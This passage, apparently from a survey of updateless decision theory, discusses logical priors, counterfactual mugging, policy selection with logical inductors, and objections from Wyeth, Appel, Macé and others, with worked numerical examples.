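2. It provides good information about the consequences of different policies.
3. It lets the agent learn from computations, however long they take.
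4. It is thin rather than small.

A small prior is a finite set of beliefs that the agent calculates once and uses to decide which computations to run next, and the results determine what it does afterwards. Such an agent has little reason to rewrite itself, because it always does whatever its first beliefs favoured, but we can infer almost nothing from this about how it will behave. An agent with a thin prior would instead evaluate policies with the same known beliefs throughout, which should make its later choices easier to analyse. Benson-Tilsen would still accept a small prior if it let the agent learn from later computations and we understood it well enough.

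He considers three mathematical forms. The simplest is a probability distribution over infinite sequences of bits, where each bit gives the truth value of one sentence. Ideally, a program could calculate the probability of any finite list of computed results in reasonable time for the list's length.

The second form is a function that takes a list of results and returns a distribution, which represents the agent's best guess about a world where the computations came out that way. If adding a result to the list always has the same effect as conditioning on it, this is the same as the first form. But adding a result can differ from conditioning on it, just as learning that a reliable calculator shows a 7 lets you conclude that the answer is 7, while supposing that somebody forced the display to show a 7 doesn't. The third form has a separate distribution for each action the agent might take.

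The first two requirements are in tension. The agent sees value in paying only if it expects the predictor to reward agents who pay, and what the predictor's program does is itself a logical fact. Suppose a completely ignorant prior treats "the predictor rewards payers" and "the predictor rewards refusers" as equally likely. Paying is then worth $2,450 and refusing $2,500, so the agent refuses. But a prior refined enough to predict the program's behaviour might already include the digit.

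A prior can include some logical knowledge without harm. If it already includes a digit, the agent will refuse to pay when the game uses that digit, but its earlier and later selves will agree about this. They conflict only over facts learned later. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that what counts as a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgment, in which case mathematics alone could not settle the question. A commenter on his post replies that there should at least be a prior that is "not actively bad".

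### Updates that the earlier self would endorse

Demski tried to construct a prior under which an agent's earlier self would approve of how its later self learns from proofs. This is why his reasoner conditions on "PA proves t" instead of on t. An agent should respond the same way to a proof found by its own theorem prover and to one produced by another computer, if it knows that both use the same logic. Christiano had pointed out that earlier proposals violated this requirement, and Demski calls updates that meet it "naturalistic".

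Suppose a slow program prints 0, 1 or 2, and the prior gives these outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. Demski requires the three probabilities to add up to 1 after the agent conditions on "PA proves that exactly one of these is true", provided PA does prove it. His random-theory prior meets this condition because it satisfies the rule that whatever PA proves is true.

Part of a policy's expected value then comes from the worlds where PA proves the theorem, and the agent calculates that part with the same probabilities its later self will have. If a choice affects only those worlds, the agent's earlier and later selves agree, and the agent acts as if it had updated normally. They disagree only when the choice also affects worlds where the theorem fails, as in counterfactual mugging.

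The proposal has two problems. First, Demski had not shown that the agent's beliefs converge as it conditions on more theorems, and he later showed, in his result about trolls, that the order of the theorems can prevent convergence. Second, "PA proves t" is not equivalent to "my later self has a proof of t", because the prior allows for a later self that holds an apparent proof of something PA doesn't prove. To rule this out, the designer would have to give the agent's own theorem prover special trust, which Demski had wanted to avoid.

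Demski later came to think he had asked for too much. An earlier self can approve of its later self's plans without being able to predict how each proof will change its beliefs. It is enough that, if told only that its later probability for a statement will be 80%, the earlier self would adopt 80% now. A patient can likewise trust a doctor's reading of a scan without knowing how to read scans. This weaker requirement lets the later self update by some method other than conditioning.

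### The attempt with universal inductors

*Universal Inductors* suggested that the inductors in Benson-Tilsen's example about pi, which receive no theorems, would suit this problem. An agent seemed able to stay ignorant of arithmetic by never conditioning these inductors on the axioms.

One design divided the agent into two parts. The first would compute a list of logical facts. The second would use the universal inductor's probabilities to choose a policy without seeing the list. The policy would assign an action to every possible list, and the agent would take the action assigned to the list that the first part had computed.

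This fails because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory it is in, not about what computations output. Like the universal prior, it can predict distant digits of pi without the axioms.

In *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018), Appel works out how such an agent would play the game. The agent refuses to pay if it expects the digit to be odd, and adopts the policy of paying if it expects the digit to be even, which costs almost nothing because it then expects never to be asked. Over many digits, it would average $5,000 a game at the stakes used here, compared with $4,950 for an agent that always pays. But this works only if the predictor doesn't change the agent's knowledge of pi when working out what the agent would have done.

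### How long to think before choosing

A more practical proposal is to think for a while and then choose a policy. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its prices to choose a program. That program then chooses an action using the prices from a much longer run. The agent learns to pay the predictor if the digit is too hard to compute during the short run.

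The same method helps when a weak predictor plays against a strong agent. Suppose the predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a smaller sum on the table. An agent that first simulates the predictor will take both the box and the smaller sum, because by then the contents are fixed. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. If the agent instead commits to leaving the smaller sum before it simulates anything, the predictor fills the box.

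*Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) distinguishes this case, where the agent that makes the choice also gets the money, from counterfactual mugging. In counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays gets nothing, and the benefit goes to a version of itself that it no longer believes exists. Whether paying is worthwhile therefore depends entirely on the prior.

In practice, much depends on when the agent stops to choose its policy. In a discussion under the 2018 post, Demski considers a mugging based on whether a large number is prime, and asks how much the agent should work out about the number first. Suppose N is near 10^100, and the predictor asks for $100 if N is composite and gives paying agents $10,000 if it is prime:

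| What the agent has worked out | Probability that N is prime | Value of paying when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the size of N | 0.43% | −$56 |
| N has no prime factor below 100 | 3.6% | $264 |
| A full test shows that N is composite | 0 | −$100 |

The agent should refuse at first, agree after a little arithmetic, and refuse again after a full test. Demski finds no clear line between too much thinking and too little. An agent that stops thinking early may base its policy on wild beliefs, while one that stops late may already know the fact it was supposed to ignore.

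Slepnev found a related difficulty. In his model, the agent looks only for short proofs, the predictor can find medium-length ones, and settling the digit takes a long proof. The agent pays, but only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. The limit that keeps it from computing the digit also keeps it from proving that the digit is hard to compute, so it can't rule out a medium-length proof that the digit is even. With such a proof, the predictor could prove that "if the digit is odd, the agent pays", since a false statement implies anything, and would reward the agent even if it refused. Demski replied that a logical inductor could learn from experience which facts are hard, and Slepnev accepted that this might work.

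### When the prior is wrong

Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), objects that an agent with a fixed logical prior may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Suppose a bad heuristic led the original prior to give a 99% probability to the digit being even. An updateless agent would then agree to pay up to $990,000 if the digit turned out to be odd, and it would still pay after finding the mistake.

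Even an accurate prior can lead to strange behaviour. If the predictor came back every week with the same digit, paying would look as good each time under the original prior as it did at first. The agent would pay $5,200 a year for the rest of its life, despite knowing since the first week that the digit was odd.

Wyeth's objection applies only to some early errors, because a policy can include checking a calculation and acting on the result. An error persists when the agent's choice affects another case to which the prior gives too much probability. A broad prior contains many such cases. If it gave a probability of one in 100,000 to a world where somebody pays $1 billion to agents who would refuse to pay in ours, that would add $10,000 to the expected value of refusing, which is more than paying is worth.

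Wyeth prefers an agent that makes commitments using everything it knows at the time. This agent would normally do a lot of mathematics before binding itself, though Wyeth concedes that it might start making commitments as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. An agent could instead update on all computations and be updateless only about physical observations. It would then lose the $4,950, but it could still bind itself in advance if it saw such a game coming.

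The difficulty arises more generally when agents try to predict one another. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who waits to see what the other does can avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this can safely keep going. A driver who commits early to going straight may make the other swerve, or may crash if the other has made the same commitment. Information helps an agent respond well, but others can exploit an agent if they know it will respond to that information.

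There is no general rule for when the benefit of the information outweighs the risk that an opponent will exploit the agent's use of it. If the agent examines a fact before deciding whether to use it, the decision already depends on the fact, and the opponent can take advantage of that. If it decides beforehand, it has to rely on its existing prior. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore commit to policies that lead to a crash.

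### Open-minded updatelessness

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) proposes letting an agent revise its original prior when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. The agent works out what prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of, and adopts the policy that is best under that prior.

They illustrate this with a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice responds. Alice gets 0 if only the predictor swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. An ordinary predictor will keep going only if it expects her to swerve, so her best policy is never to swerve. But the predictor keeps going anyway, and Alice realises for the first time that some predictors might be reckless enough to do so whatever her policy is.

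If Alice now thinks she should have given reckless predictors a probability of 1/2, never swerving had an expected value of −5, compared with −1 for swerving. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves, as she would for any probability above 10%. But an ordinary predictor that knows this can keep going to make her think of reckless predictors, and so gain at her expense. She could prevent this by refusing to revise her policy, but she would then crash into every reckless predictor. Macé and colleagues think it is better to accept some exploitation.

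Their proposal deals with missing possibilities but does not settle how to handle logical uncertainty. In counterfactual mugging, the agent knew from the start that the digit might be odd, so learning that it is odd reveals no new possibility, and an open-minded agent still pays. An answer to Wyeth would also have to let the agent correct a badly chosen probability. But once the agent knows the digit, it might decide that its prior should have given odd a probability of 1. It would then refuse to pay, just as if it had updated. Macé and colleagues do not say how to tell a correction from an update.

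### What the predictor has to imagine

If the digit is even, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done had it been odd. Running the agent won't show this, because the agent will compute the digit and find that it is even. Nesov suggested that the predictor could edit the agent's program, replacing the result of the calculation with "odd" and running the rest. Wei Dai objected that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if the digit were different, just as there is none to what they would do if 1 were even. The result depends on how the predictor makes the edit. The problem is well defined if the predictor instead tells the agent that the digit is odd and the agent believes it.

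Garrabrant argues that the agent should pay even if it computes an odd digit. It might be the edited copy, whose calculation may be wrong, and in that case paying earns the real agent $10,000.

Appel doubts that the predictor could make such an edit cleanly in a logical inductor. The inductor's traders include programs that calculate pi by standard methods, by random sampling, in encrypted form, and with checks that detect tampering. To change one digit consistently, the predictor would have to change more and more of mathematics. If it changes only the calculations it recognises, an inductor with well-hidden calculations will still predict an even digit and adopt the policy of paying, while one with obvious calculations will refuse. The predictor then rewards only the first inductor because of how the two calculate pi, which Appel considers unfair.

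Appel also shows that an agent should update on any information that the predictor leaves unchanged. Suppose that a clue is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and matches a second bit 75% of the time. The predictor asks for $1 if the second bit is 0 and gives paying agents $2 if it is 1. An agent that always pays earns $0.50 on average. An agent that pays only when the clue is 1 earns

1/2 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

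This assumes the predictor keeps the clue the same when it considers a different second bit. Under this assumption, the agent should learn everything the predictor holds fixed before choosing a policy for the rest. Appel's proof uses ordinary probabilities and does not quite cover logical induction.

### A prior that gets better

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes the same point with a coin of unknown bias. You see some practice flips, then the predictor flips the coin again. It asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it gives $100 to agents that pay when asked. If all ten practice flips come up heads and every bias was equally likely beforehand, the probability of another head is 11/12. If the predictor considers only what you would do after seeing those ten heads, you should refuse, because paying is worthwhile only when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If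 the predictor averages over everything you might have seen, you should pay.

Demski and colleagues hope that an agent could treat the early stages of its thinking in the same way. They call the prior of an agent with limited computation "terrible", because a logical inductor's first prices can be almost anything. Ideally, the agent would replace its early beliefs with later, better ones, except where it had a good reason to remain updateless.

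They also prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on its behaviour. This is because any policy that includes self-modification can be replaced by one that produces the same behaviour without it. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they need stronger assumptions. One is roughly that the agent knows how good its next action will be before it knows what the action is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens this assumption by allowing an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns.

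Appel's *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* approaches limited computation differently. It separates an action's ordinary effects from its effects on other possible versions of the agent, and limits the total weight of the effects on other versions. If situations like counterfactual mugging are rare, ordinary effects will probably determine most of the agent's choices.

Demski and colleagues also need something to treat as an observation when they apply UDT to a logical inductor, because the inductor's traders update on computations without stating the results. They use Bayesian logical induction, an unpublished idea of Eisenstat's. A complete list of tomorrow's prices is too long for today's traders to bet on, so one can assign probabilities to such lists without breaking the logical induction criterion. Eisenstat requires that today's probability for each sentence, conditional on a particular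 list, equal the sentence's price on that list. Today's price must also equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which ordinary logical inductors guarantee only in the limit. When tomorrow's prices arrive, conditioning on them gives exactly the new probabilities.

This makes each day's change a Bayesian update and lets a policy assign an action to each possible list. But the rules also allow a useless solution in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, so any change has probability zero. The agent also needs sensible beliefs about the consequences of each policy. Demski and colleagues conjecture that adding some version of two requirements would be enough to adapt UDT to agents with limited computation. The first is that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. Martín Soto proposed the second, which is that an agent who believes a general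 law also believes each of its instances, even those too long for the market to price.
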